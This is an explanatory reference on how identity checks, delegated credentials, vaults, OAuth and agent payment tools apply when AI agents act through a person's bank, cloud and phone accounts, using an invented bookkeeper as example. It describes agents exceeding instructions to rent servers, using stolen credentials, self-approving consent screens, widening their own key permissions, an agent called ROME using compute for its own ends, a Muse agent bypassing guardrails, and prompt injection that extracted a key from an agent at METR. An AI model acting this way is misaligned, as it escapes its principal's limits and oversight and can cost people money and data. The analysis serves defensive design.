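# What identity checks still block when AI agents use a person's verified accounts

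## What an identity check establishes, and when

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. To arrange a trip, it may search for flights, fill in the booking form and pay. Much of this work uses accounts, such as a bank account to move money, a cloud account for computing power, and a phone number to receive the codes that other services send to confirm a login. Companies that provide such accounts often want to know who their customers are, and US law requires banks to find out. A bank or other service establishes who a customer is through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, mostly when the customer opens an account.

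Evaluations in 2025 reported that agents struggled with such checks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the identity check for cloud computing as a step that models could not reliably complete. That evidence is ageing, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that scores on its own tests of this general kind of task rose through 2025. The institute also warns that its tests are simplified, so an agent that passes them may not pass a real bank's checks.

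An agent that works for somebody may never face the check itself, because its principal (the person or company on whose behalf it acts and whose accounts it uses) may have gone through KYC years ago. The agent needs a delegated credential, which is a password, session, token, key or card number that lets it use the principal's account. Whether identity checks stop the agent then depends on which steps require a verified legal identity (together, the identity barrier) and on whether someone with such an identity will lend it.

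Joan Pruitt, an invented account holder, is a self-employed bookkeeper in Ohio. She has a checking account, a cloud account where she keeps her clients' ledgers, and a mobile phone number. Companies run four kinds of check on accounts like hers: identity proofing at opening, authentication at login, authorisation of each action, and monitoring afterwards. People commonly call all four "verification", but a company uses different information in each and learns different things about Joan.

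### Identity proofing

Identity proofing uses documents, records or a live image to link an account to a real person. The main US standard comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes it for federal agencies but lets anyone use it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines proofing as establishing a relationship between someone who uses an online service and a real-life person, "to some degree of assurance". Proofing has three steps. Resolution collects enough evidence and personal details to single out one individual among the people the service deals with. Validation checks the evidence and details against authoritative or credible sources to confirm that the evidence is genuine and the details are accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the rightful owner of the evidence and not, for example, someone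 who found another person's passport. The service then normally opens an account record and binds one or more authenticators to it. An authenticator is something the account holder possesses and controls, such as a password or a cryptographic device.

The standard has three increasingly strict assurance levels, plus a category with no proofing, where the service need not link the applicant to any particular person. The lowest level aims to limit automated mass enrolment and catch synthetic identities. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter checks of ownership, but a service may still run the whole process remotely with no staff present. Only the top level requires a trained representative to deal with the applicant on site and collect a biometric, such as a fingerprint. At the lower levels, software would face checks of documents, records and images, all of which someone could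 try to fake. NIST (2025) evidently considered this risk, since the same revision of the guidelines adds controls against injection attacks and forged media, including deepfakes.

An agent cannot pass proofing under its own name, however capable it becomes. Temoshok and colleagues restrict the words "subject" and "person" to natural persons. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly conclude that an agent has no legal personhood and that its identity derives from a human or an organisation. An agent that "passes KYC" has therefore used someone else's identity or an invented one. A low score on a test of whether agents can pass KYC may reflect weak skills at forgery and web forms, or a refusal to forge, but it does not mean that the agent lacked a document it could have obtained honestly.

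Banks have their own rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Before opening Joan's account, the bank must obtain her name, date of birth, street address and taxpayer number. It must then verify her identity, either from documents such as a driving licence or passport or by other means, such as comparing her details with a consumer reporting agency's records. It must also check whether she appears on any designated government list of known or suspected terrorists. The bank must form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer, a standard well short of certainty.

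Under this rule, the bank must collect the four pieces of information before opening an account, but it need only verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. An account can therefore be in use before the bank has confirmed whose it is. The bank's written procedures should cover the terms on which a customer may use the account in the meantime and, if verification fails, when the bank closes the account and when it files a suspicious activity report.

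Once the bank has identified Joan, the rule seldom requires it to do so again. Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP* explains that the legal definition of "customer" excludes a person who already has an account at the bank, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who that person is. Joan can therefore add a savings account next year without being identified again, unless the bank chooses to ask. A second bank may also rely on the first bank's identification if the reliance is reasonable, the first bank is under federal anti-money-laundering supervision, and a contract requires the first bank to certify its programme every year.

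Past identity checks also provide evidence for new ones. Temoshok and colleagues accept as "fair" evidence, the weakest of their three grades, items whose issuer followed formal identification procedures. Their examples of such issuers are financial institutions subject to the customer identification rule and mobile operators setting up a phone account. Joan's bank account and phone number therefore count towards her next identity check elsewhere. An agent with access to both has part of what that check requires, although the service must still verify that the applicant owns the evidence.

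Companies can also be bank customers, so they too can be principals with verified accounts. To verify a company, the bank may rely on articles of incorporation or a government-issued business licence. Under this rule, the bank looks into the individuals who control the account only when its risk assessment calls for this and it cannot verify the company by the usual methods.

Cloud computing had no settled equivalent in January 2025, when *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) described KYC checks by providers of computing power as something researchers had proposed. Joan's imaginary cloud provider asked for an email address, a phone number and a debit card, but never saw her licence. In effect, it relied on the checks her bank and phone operator had already made.

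### The checks that recur

Joan authenticates when she logs in to her bank account. NIST's glossary describes authentication as an exchange of messages in which a claimant demonstrates possession and control of one or more valid authenticators. Joan enters her password and perhaps a code from her phone. This shows the bank that whoever is logging in controls the authenticators it bound to her account when she enrolled. The bank infers that the user is Joan, but the inference holds only as long as she keeps those authenticators to herself. If she gives an agent her password and reads it the code, the login still succeeds.

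Some login methods require evidence that the user meant to log in, such as a button press. NIST calls this "authentication intent" and presents it as a countermeasure against malware that would otherwise authenticate an attacker without the user's knowledge. NIST says one-time codes establish intent by the way they work. That is reasonable when a person has to read the code and type it in, but much less so when an agent can open Joan's messages and copy the code itself. Even if Joan does press a button, the bank learns only that she wanted a session to begin, not what she expects the agent to do in it.

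Many organisations have given agents access in much this way. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a login), and the rest use credentials inherited from human users.

Authorisation comes next, and it happens with every action. NIST defines "authorize" as a decision to grant access, "typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". When Joan sends $400 to a supplier, the bank's software checks the request against her account's permissions, balance and daily limit to decide whether the account may make the payment. The bank gets new evidence of who is asking only if the payment looks risky enough to trigger a step-up check, which asks for an extra proof such as a fingerprint or face scan and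 in effect authenticates her again mid-session.

South and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every patient record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a stock caveat, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. Each check worked as designed, but the portal had no way to detect that its user was an agent with limits of its own. South and colleagues propose a credential that would let a service verify that the user is an AI agent, identify the person it acts for, and check which actions that person has allowed.

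Monitoring continues in the background after these checks. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, banks must keep watching for suspicious transactions and report those they find. They must also keep their customer records current, putting in more or less effort depending on the risk. The bank judges from the stream of transactions whether the activity looks suspicious. An agent that pays Joan's usual suppliers in the usual amounts gives the bank little to notice, whereas Joan herself could raise suspicion by buying a car. Proofing mostly happens once, but monitoring can lead a bank to repeat it. If the bank grows suspicious, or decides that its records on a risky customer are out of date, it can ask the customer to identify herself again.

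With invented particulars, Joan's three accounts look like this:

| Check | Bank account | Cloud account | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Once, in 2019, with her driving licence | None of its own; email, phone number and debit card at sign-up | Once, in 2014, at the operator's shop |
| Authentication | About twice a week | Every few days for Joan; every night for the key in her backup script | A few times a year, when she changes her plan online |
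| Authorisation | Every payment and transfer | Every request to read a file or start a server | Every call and message |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Continuous, mainly for unpaid bills and sudden jumps in use | Continuous, mainly for spam |

Joan's backup script has used her cloud account every night for years, with a key she created once, and nobody has thought of it as an identity problem. An agent with the same key connects to the provider in the same way, but it can do anything the key permits, while the script only makes backups.

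### Five situations

How far an agent gets past these checks depends on whose name is on the account and what that person knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes AI systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine human control from misaligned systems, whose behaviour conflicts with what their developers or users intended. This distinction is too coarse for identity checks, because a misaligned agent may be using an honest person's accounts, or no person's accounts at all. The five situations below are this reference's own classification.

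1. A principal knows the harmful aim and consents to it. Joan wants to defraud her clients and has the agent do the work. She can log in, approve payments and sit for a face scan whenever a company asks, and she can open further accounts in her own name.

2. A person helps without knowing the aim. A stranger offers Joan $50 to open a cloud account and pass on the password, for what she takes to be a market-research firm. Her identity is real and the proofing may be a week old. Her help lasts until some request strikes her as odd.

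3. A principal consented to something else, and the agent exceeds its instructions. Joan asked for help with her invoices, and the agent rents servers on her cloud account for a purpose she never gave it. She handed over every credential herself. She might well refuse a face scan for a purchase she does not recognise, assuming she reads the prompt before looking into the camera.

4. Someone has taken the account holder's credentials, or the agent has taken them itself. Joan is no longer the principal, since the agent uses her accounts without acting on her behalf. The logins work until she or the bank notices, and she has every reason to put a stop to them.

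5. There is no person at all. The agent has neither a principal nor anyone's stolen account. It must get through proofing with an identity that is not its own, or keep to services that do not ask for one.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. A helper who begins to suspect the aim and carries on for the money is becoming a consenting principal. The bank also can't easily distinguish an agent that exceeds its instructions from one that uses stolen credentials, because in both cases the bank's records show that a customer it identified in 2019 logged in with the right password. It may learn which happened only when Joan calls to dispute a payment, and even then it has to take her word for what she told the agent to do.

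## How agents log in and pay through a person's accounts

Suppose Joan calls her bank to dispute a payment her agent made. If the agent logged in with her password, the bank's records name only Joan, the principal, and the bank cannot tell that an agent was acting. This is called impersonation. In on-behalf-of access, the credential names both Joan and the agent, so the bank can see that software made the payment and whose authority it had.

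Two other arrangements fall between these. A password vault lets an agent use a password without reading it, and an OAuth token gives an application limited access to an account. The choice among the four arrangements affects how narrowly Joan can limit the agent and how easily she can withdraw its credential (revocation), but it doesn't affect identity proofing. Her bank checked her driving licence in 2019, and the agent would benefit from that check under any of the four.

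### Passwords and live sessions

Joan's quickest option is to type her password into a chat with the agent. Once the agent has logged in, it can do whatever she can do on the bank's website, including adding a payee or changing her postal address. She may tell it to look only at last month's statement, but that limit works only if the agent follows it, and the bank doesn't know about it. South and colleagues warn that limits in a prompt can fail in many ways. They have the same concern about a user who pastes a card number into the chat and asks the agent to stay within a budget.

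Joan can also log in herself and let the agent take over the browser. After a login, a website usually stores a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every request so that the user doesn't have to enter her password again. While the session lasts, the agent can do as much as it could with the password. Joan would have to return only for a step-up check, in which the website asks for further proof of identity during a session.

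Programs reach a service more often through an API, an interface for software, than through its web pages. With an API, the service can check what each program may do. An agent that clicks through the ordinary web pages bypasses those controls, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The white paper calls it "nearly impossible" to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. That may be a little strong, since typing speed or a network address in a data centre can hint that an agent is acting. But these hints don't reveal which agent it is or what the user allowed it to do.

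Such broad access matters most when an agent makes a mistake. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and later posted that it had deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Revoking the agent's access is also clumsy. Joan has to change her password, then enter the new one on her phone and in anything else that used the old one. Some sites keep open sessions logged in after a password change, so she must also find the setting that signs out every device.

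### Vaults

A credential vault keeps the real password where the model cannot read it. The agent uses a placeholder string that is useless anywhere else. When the agent submits a login form, separate software replaces the placeholder with the real password just before the request leaves the machine. Varlock's *smolvm*, a set of instructions for developers, describes a typical setup in which the agent runs inside a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) and has only placeholders there. A proxy outside the virtual machine inserts the real secrets into the agent's traffic.

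The bank receives Joan's ordinary password with no sign that a vault supplied it, so the agent is still impersonating Joan. The vault benefits Joan because agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make the agent reveal everything it holds gets only a useless string. The attacker might still get the agent to log in and pay the wrong person, because the vault doesn't control what the agent does after login.

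The software around a vault can add its own limits. Deno, which offers sandboxes for running untrusted code, lets a developer list the internet hosts that a program may contact. Even if someone tricks the code into calling a different host, the credentials do not go there. For Joan, a similar rule could ensure that her bank password only goes to her bank, but it would not stop the agent from emptying the account once it had logged in.

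To revoke access, she deletes the entry from the vault. The agent can no longer log in, and she can keep her password instead of changing it everywhere. But the bank doesn't know about the deletion, and a session the agent has already opened may continue until it expires.

### OAuth tokens

OAuth is a protocol that lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another. In an example from South and colleagues, a user lets an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. OAuth's designers wanted such access to continue while the user was offline, which makes OAuth convenient for agents, since they may work overnight.

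Suppose Joan keeps her invoices with an online accounting service and wants the agent to read them. The agent's software sends her to the service's own login page, so the agent never handles her password. After she logs in, the service shows a consent screen listing the permissions the agent wants (OAuth calls them scopes), such as reading or creating invoices. If she agrees, the service sends back a short-lived code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request. The current version of OAuth requires the software to prove, when it exchanges the code, that it is the same program that started the process, so anyone who intercepts the code cannot use it.

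Joan can choose only among the scopes that the service offers. If the accounting service has a scope for reading invoices, she can limit the agent to that, but if the only scope is "full access", OAuth doesn't restrict what the agent can do in her account. The consent screen is also meant for a person to read, but an agent that already controls the browser in which Joan is logged in could, in principle, click "allow" itself, and the service would record that as Joan's consent.

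Unlike a password, OAuth gives the accounting service a client ID for each application, so the service can record which application acted in Joan's account. But South considers a client ID uninformative about agents because it does little to distinguish them from ordinary software. The ID may identify an assistant that millions of people use without showing which instance acted or what model it ran on.

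Some client IDs provide even less information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, relied on a scheme that let any program register itself and receive credentials. The white paper criticises this scheme for creating large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. In Joan's case, the accounting service would know that she had approved some application but might be unable to find out who made it.

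Joan can revoke an agent's OAuth token by removing the agent from the service's list of connected applications. Her password stays the same, and her other applications keep working. Removal may not take effect immediately, because many services accept an access token until it expires without checking with the issuer each time. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so an agent that works for days needs a way to renew them, and revocation has to stop the renewals as well.

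### Tokens that name the agent

On-behalf-of access builds on OAuth but puts the agent's identity into the token itself. A token for Joan's bank might contain the following, with invented values:

```json
{
  "iss": "ohio-bank-login",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" },
  "scope": "statements.read payments.draft",
  "exp": 1796083200
}
```

Each entry is a claim. The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, which is the bank's login server. The server digitally signs the whole token, so the agent cannot change an entry without invalidating the signature. The "sub" claim (for subject) identifies Joan, who delegated the authority. The "act" claim (for actor) contains its own "sub", which identifies the agent. The agent may read statements and draft payments, but it may not send payments. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here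 midnight Universal Time at the start of 1 December 2026.

When the agent drafts a payment, the bank can log both identifiers. It can also apply a lower limit to agents than to customers, or cut off invoice-agent-07 without affecting Joan's own access. The token shows that Joan let this agent draft payments until December, but not that she wanted this particular payment. The only legal identity behind the token is still Joan's.

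South argues that this kind of delegation should replace impersonation, mainly for the sake of accountability. Services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, which the white paper describes as "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Investigators then cannot trace a harmful action to the agent that took it, and an honest user has no good way to show that she didn't take it herself. The white paper also presents impersonation itself as a security risk.

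Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be legally responsible for what an agent does if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has permission. South and colleagues are unsure how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents, and they would rather let the third party check the permission than guess at it. Their January 2025 scheme uses three tokens to make this check possible.

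To use the scheme, Joan first logs in to an OpenID Provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's logins to other websites. The provider issues a user ID token about her, as in an everyday login. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets an agent-ID token, which contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its capabilities and limits. Joan then signs a delegation token, which is new in this scheme. It refers to the other two tokens by a hash, a short string computed from their contents, which ties her to this agent. It also specifies what the agent may do and includes an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. A service verifies the tokens before granting access.

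The sample token above needs fewer components, because a single server issues it and it holds both identities. But the user's signature on the delegation token is better evidence that she knowingly gave the agent those powers.

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which defines what an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report, from resource scoping, which limits the files, accounts or tools it may use. They would rely mainly on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce it even when someone has tricked the model. A user might write that an agent may work in the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal access rules, which the user checks before they take effect. The user may miss a mistake in the translation, and this is more likely when the rules are long.

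The scheme has other drawbacks, which South and colleagues acknowledge. A user may have to sign in separately to every service her agent uses. The OpenID Provider takes part in each sign-in, so it can track everything the agent does for her. Some limits also work only if the outside service enforces them. For example, a delegation token that forbids transfers above $500 achieves little if the bank's software doesn't check the limit.

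Older systems can also undo the benefit of tokens that name each agent. If an outside service accepts only a plain API key, a company may send all its outside requests through a gateway that swaps the tokens for that key. The white paper recommends such gateways as a bridge to older software. The company's own logs would still show which agent acted, but the outside service could identify only the company.

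Agents that delegate to other agents pose a harder problem. If Joan's agent asks a second agent to chase late payers, the second should receive less authority than the first. Under one method, the first agent asks a central server for a narrower token. This is slower, but it lets Joan revoke all access in one place. Other token formats let the first agent make a narrower copy itself without contacting the issuer. If Joan then revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to extend the revocation to copies already passed further down the chain. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved and suggests giving each token a fixed number of uses to limit the damage if revocation comes late.

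All these credentials require Joan to have an account already. The white paper also describes KYAPay, a protocol for an agent's first contact with a new service. It combines verified identity claims and payment information in one token, so that the agent can sign up and pay in a single step. Its designers call this process "Know Your Agent", by analogy with KYC. The verified identity must still belong to a person or company behind the agent. If services accept such tokens, an agent could use one earlier identity check to open new accounts, although a bank would still have to meet its own legal duty to identify customers.

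### Muse

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, combines several of these forms. It can send email, fill in forms, book travel and buy things. To do this, it needs to connect to the user's email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home services, SiliconANGLE reports. It reportedly passed 500,000 daily users within a few weeks of launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts*.

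Each Muse user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own browser. The machine keeps running after the user closes the app, so Muse can go on using her accounts. A separate program on the same machine, Sentinel, checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

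Axios reports that users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Joan could let Muse read her email for a week but not send any. Meta's software enforces that limit, so it can apply even if the email provider would give full access to anyone with her password. The limit depends on Sentinel correctly identifying what each request would do.

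Muse keeps passwords in a vault. The announcement says that Muse can use credentials without seeing them, including a password that the user types into its browser herself. *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article from AI Central, says that a separate program stores the real passwords and OAuth tokens and gives the model substitutes, and that the real ones go into a request only as it leaves for the network.

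When Muse logs in to a website with a stored password, the website receives much the same login as it would from the user, so this kind of login is still impersonation. With OAuth, the website can at least record which application is connecting. Meta keeps the fullest record and shows each user what Muse has done and plans to do. If Joan disputed a payment, she could offer this record as evidence. Her bank would have to get it from her or from Meta, since the bank's own logs might contain nothing about Muse.

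To pay, Muse can use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a card number that works only once, so the user's real card details stay hidden. This is about as narrow as a payment credential can be, and nothing remains to revoke after the purchase. But if Joan puts her debit card into Link, each one-time number still draws on her ordinary checking account, and identity proofing for that account was completed seven years before Muse bought anything.

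Users can disconnect a service or change its permissions at any time. Muse also prompts the user for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and the response is often the only recent evidence of what the user wants.

Most public information about these protections comes from Meta, but problems have appeared in early use. AI Central cites a Reuters report on employees who tested Muse around launch week. One used it to manage travel for a three-week honeymoon, but another's agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta has also fixed a flaw that exposed access tokens on test machines before the launch, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

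At launch, only company policy restricted what Meta's employees could see on a user's machine. Meta plans a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would protect Joan's passwords from Meta's employees, but her bank would see the same logins as before.

### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports that the company built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and that it works only with dots, the always-on agents inside ChatGPT. The first users are American ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

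Suppose Joan has this plan and wants her dot to buy printer toner. She first adds a card to the wallet through a secure form, which she does only once. Her bank may ask for a one-time verification at this point, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. She must be an adult living in the United States, with a US billing address and a card from a US issuer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* adds that Chase customers must be the primary holder of the account and that the wallet does not yet accept virtual cards.

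The dot finds the toner and goes as far as the checkout. Joan's screen then shows the shop, the items, the total and the card, along with any shipping or subscription terms. She approves with a fingerprint or Face ID, and OpenAI keeps a record of what she authorised.

Her fingerprint is much better evidence than a password she once gave an agent, because it shows that someone whose finger the phone recognises approved this order at this price. NIST looks for signs that a user meant to log in, and the wallet also ties her approval to a specific purchase. But this is still authentication, and nobody checks her driving licence again.

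After Joan approves, the payment network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot can enter these details at an ordinary checkout, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains. The charge goes to Joan's card, but neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number. Business Today describes the token as single-use, which would make it similar to Link's one-time cards.

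Even after Joan approves the purchase, the bank that issued the card decides whether to authorise the charge, as it would for any other purchase, and the shop decides whether to accept the order. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI advises customers to look for the shop's own confirmation, because an approved payment does not always mean a completed order.

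The card networks have moved some way towards on-behalf-of access. Visa, describing its partnership with OpenAI, says it ties its payment tokens to specific agents and specific uses. Such a token would let the network link a charge to both Joan's card and an agent, much as the "sub" and "act" claims identify the person and the agent at login.

The shop may instead learn about the agent from a signature on its requests. OpenAI advises merchants to recognise requests signed using Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets an agent's operator prove that web traffic comes from its agents. South notes that such a signature authenticates the platform behind the agent. The shop can confirm that its visitor is one of OpenAI's agents, but the signature does not show what Joan has allowed it to buy.

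These records matter most when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in June that banks have worried about customers who let an agent use a card and then claim they never authorised the purchase. Visa intends to handle such disputes under its usual rules, which depend on whether the customer meant to buy the item and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. If Joan asked for toner and the shop correctly filled an order for ink, the fault lies with the agent. Visa is changing its token system and the data it collects to handle such cases.

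### Approval in advance

OpenAI expects to relax the requirement that Joan approve each purchase with a fingerprint. The company wants users to be able to approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. It says biometric checks and authorisation records would support the additional safeguards. Business Today reports that users can already set spending limits, but Asianet Newsable and Hindustan Times say such controls were not part of the initial rollout. The reports mention no plan to relax the requirement that the bank approve each charge.

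A good reason to ask for fewer approvals is that people who face too many requests begin to approve them without reading, which the OpenID white paper calls consent fatigue. It gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to rearrange an advertising budget. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and nobody could review each one. Meta's executives told Axios that they were also concerned about consent fatigue, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets less risky ones go ahead if the user has already authorised them.

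Alternatively, a service could let routine payments through and ask the user to approve only requests that look risky. An existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets an agent's software send an approval request to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits. The request can include a message explaining the proposed action, which helps if the user gave the original instruction hours or days earlier. Somebody still has to decide which requests are risky, and South and colleagues warn that mistakes can lead to too many prompts or leave a serious action unreviewed.

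Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows how a user could approve an agent's purchases in advance. The user signs an Intent Mandate, which records her general instruction. When the agent finds something to buy, she normally signs a Cart Mandate for that specific purchase. For a task she authorised beforehand, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate on her behalf, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

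How well advance approval limits an agent depends on the conditions attached to it. Software can easily check whether an order costs less than $200. A rule for "office supplies" is harder to write, because a shop that sells paper and toner may also sell laptops and gift cards. Joan would notice a gift card on the approval screen, but if she had approved $200 of office supplies a month earlier, she might not see the purchase until she read her card statement.

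## What a verified cloud or phone account lets an agent do

When Joan's agent buys something with her card through ChatGPT Wallet, she approves the order with a fingerprint. A cloud account usually doesn't require that step. An agent with the right key can rent a server, install software and leave it running, and the provider adds the cost to a bill that Joan may not read for weeks. Many companies send codes to her phone number to confirm that a login or a new account is hers, so the number helps the agent pass checks at companies where she has no account yet.

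### From a key to a running server

Joan gave her cloud provider her contact and debit card details when she signed up, so her agent doesn't have to. Suppose she wants the agent to sort thousands of scanned receipts with an image-recognition model that is too large for her laptop. She creates an access key in the provider's settings, which typically has two parts. The agent sends the first part, an identifier, openly with each request. It keeps the second part secret and uses it to compute a signature on the request. The provider repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the sender had the secret, but not who the sender was.

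To start a server, the agent sends a signed request that specifies the type of machine, the region and the software to load. The provider's system checks the signature, then whether the key's permissions cover the request, and then whether the account's limits allow another machine. If all three checks pass, the server is usually running within minutes and the charges begin. The agent can then copy the receipts to the server and run the model. Joan can close her laptop, since the server doesn't depend on it.

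She can limit each key to specific actions, such as reading one folder of receipts, or starting servers without access to her clients' ledgers. She should be most careful with permission to create new keys or change what existing keys may do, because an agent with that permission could widen its own access. People often grant too much access because a narrow key makes the agent stop with an error whenever the task needs something they did not foresee.

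Many cloud providers also offer roles, which are sets of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time, often an hour or so, using temporary credentials from the provider. If the agent already runs on a server in Joan's account, the provider can supply these credentials to the server automatically, so Joan has no permanent secret to store or lose. But any program that controls the server can use the role for as long as it stays in control. An agent may not need a role to use computing power that its operator has already rented. For example, an agent called ROME used cloud processors for its own ends.

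Revocation works differently here than with a bank login. If Joan deletes the key, the provider rejects the agent's next request, but servers the agent has already started generally keep running and costing money. She has to find and stop those separately, perhaps in regions where she never meant to rent anything.

### What quotas and budgets hold back

A quota limits how much of a resource an account can use at one time. Providers are especially careful with graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, because they are expensive and in demand. A new account's quota for them is often zero or close to it, so the customer must ask for more, and the provider may consider the account's payment history before agreeing. An agent that inherits an old account with a large quota has an advantage over one that opens a new account, even if both accounts passed the same identity check.

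At many providers, a budget only triggers a warning when spending passes a set amount. It doesn't limit total spending unless the customer separately arranges for services to stop, so spending can go far past the budget. In an invented example, Joan has a quota of eight graphics processors and a budget of $600, and the provider charges $3 an hour for each processor. The agent starts all eight and leaves them on.

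| What happens at $600 | Time running | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider stops the servers | 25 hours | 200 | $600 |
| The provider emails Joan, who reads the message 60 hours later | 85 hours | 680 | $2,040 |
| Nothing, and Joan sees the bill after 30 days | 720 hours | 5,760 | $17,280 |

Every row has the same quota, which limits the agent to eight processors at a time. That is enough to run a fairly large language model but far too few to train a leading one. Only the hard stop limits total usage, and it may take effect late because providers can take hours to add up their customers' usage.

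Cloud providers also watch for abuse, and may restrict or suspend an account after a sudden jump in spending, complaints from other networks or traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Suspension can cut Joan off from her ledgers as well as the agent's servers. The provider may also ask for an identity document before it restores the account. An agent on its own probably could not supply one. Joan could send her licence the same afternoon, and might well do so if she believed the agent was still sorting receipts.

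### The theft of a key from METR

A key works for whoever holds it. In March 2026 an attacker stole one from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, at some expense to METR (METR, 2026). Unlike Joan's key, the stolen one could not rent servers, because it was for sending requests to an AI developer's public models.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a rented Amazon server, behind a Google login. The researcher had built the app with an AI coding tool, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key and got it. METR suspects the attacker found the system by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

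Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. At the $3 an hour in Joan's example, that would rent about 400 graphics processors day and night for three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free. Whatever the developer knew about METR as a customer gave no protection, because the attacker's requests used METR's key.

METR was not paying for these credits, so it had no large bill to attract its attention. Its staff run large evaluations and were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages. The internal dashboard did not show every user when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a rate limit. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. A budget like Joan's $600 one would have been an improvement, even if it only triggered a warning.

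A credential vault would have stopped the agent from disclosing the key but might not have prevented the loss. The attacker also installed a separate login key on the server to keep access, and could perhaps have sent requests from there through the vault.

When METR recognised the problem, it revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and now monitors them for unusual use. These measures are sensible, but they all depend on someone at METR noticing unusual use of a valid key.

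Some keys give access to restricted models as well as a spending allowance. METR mentions that certain models now come with know-your-customer (KYC) restrictions, meaning that a developer offers them only to customers it has checked. Someone who stole a key to such a model would be able to use it without being checked, unless the developer also looked at where the requests came from or what they contained.

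### Identification rules for cloud customers

US banks must identify their customers, but cloud providers still have no general duty to do so. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, noted when announcing the proposal that other industries already have similar requirements.

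Under the proposal, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, and verify the customer's identity from documents or by other means, before opening an account. This would apply to free trials too. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, defined as anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control over it. Requiring verification before the account opens is stricter than the rule for banks, which may verify a customer shortly afterwards. However, another clause of the proposal seems to allow restricted use of an account while the provider is still trying to verify the customer.

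Under the proposal, the provider would also keep verifying who controls a foreign customer's account, in part by recording the internet addresses from which the customer uses it, with the date and time. An agent running in a data centre would usually connect from a different address than the customer does, so these records could show that something had changed, but not whether the customer had approved the change.

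None of this would affect Joan, because the proposal exempts US persons once the provider has made reasonable efforts to confirm their status. The term includes anyone located in the United States. A foreign company would have to pass the check, but its agents could then use the account with an ordinary key.

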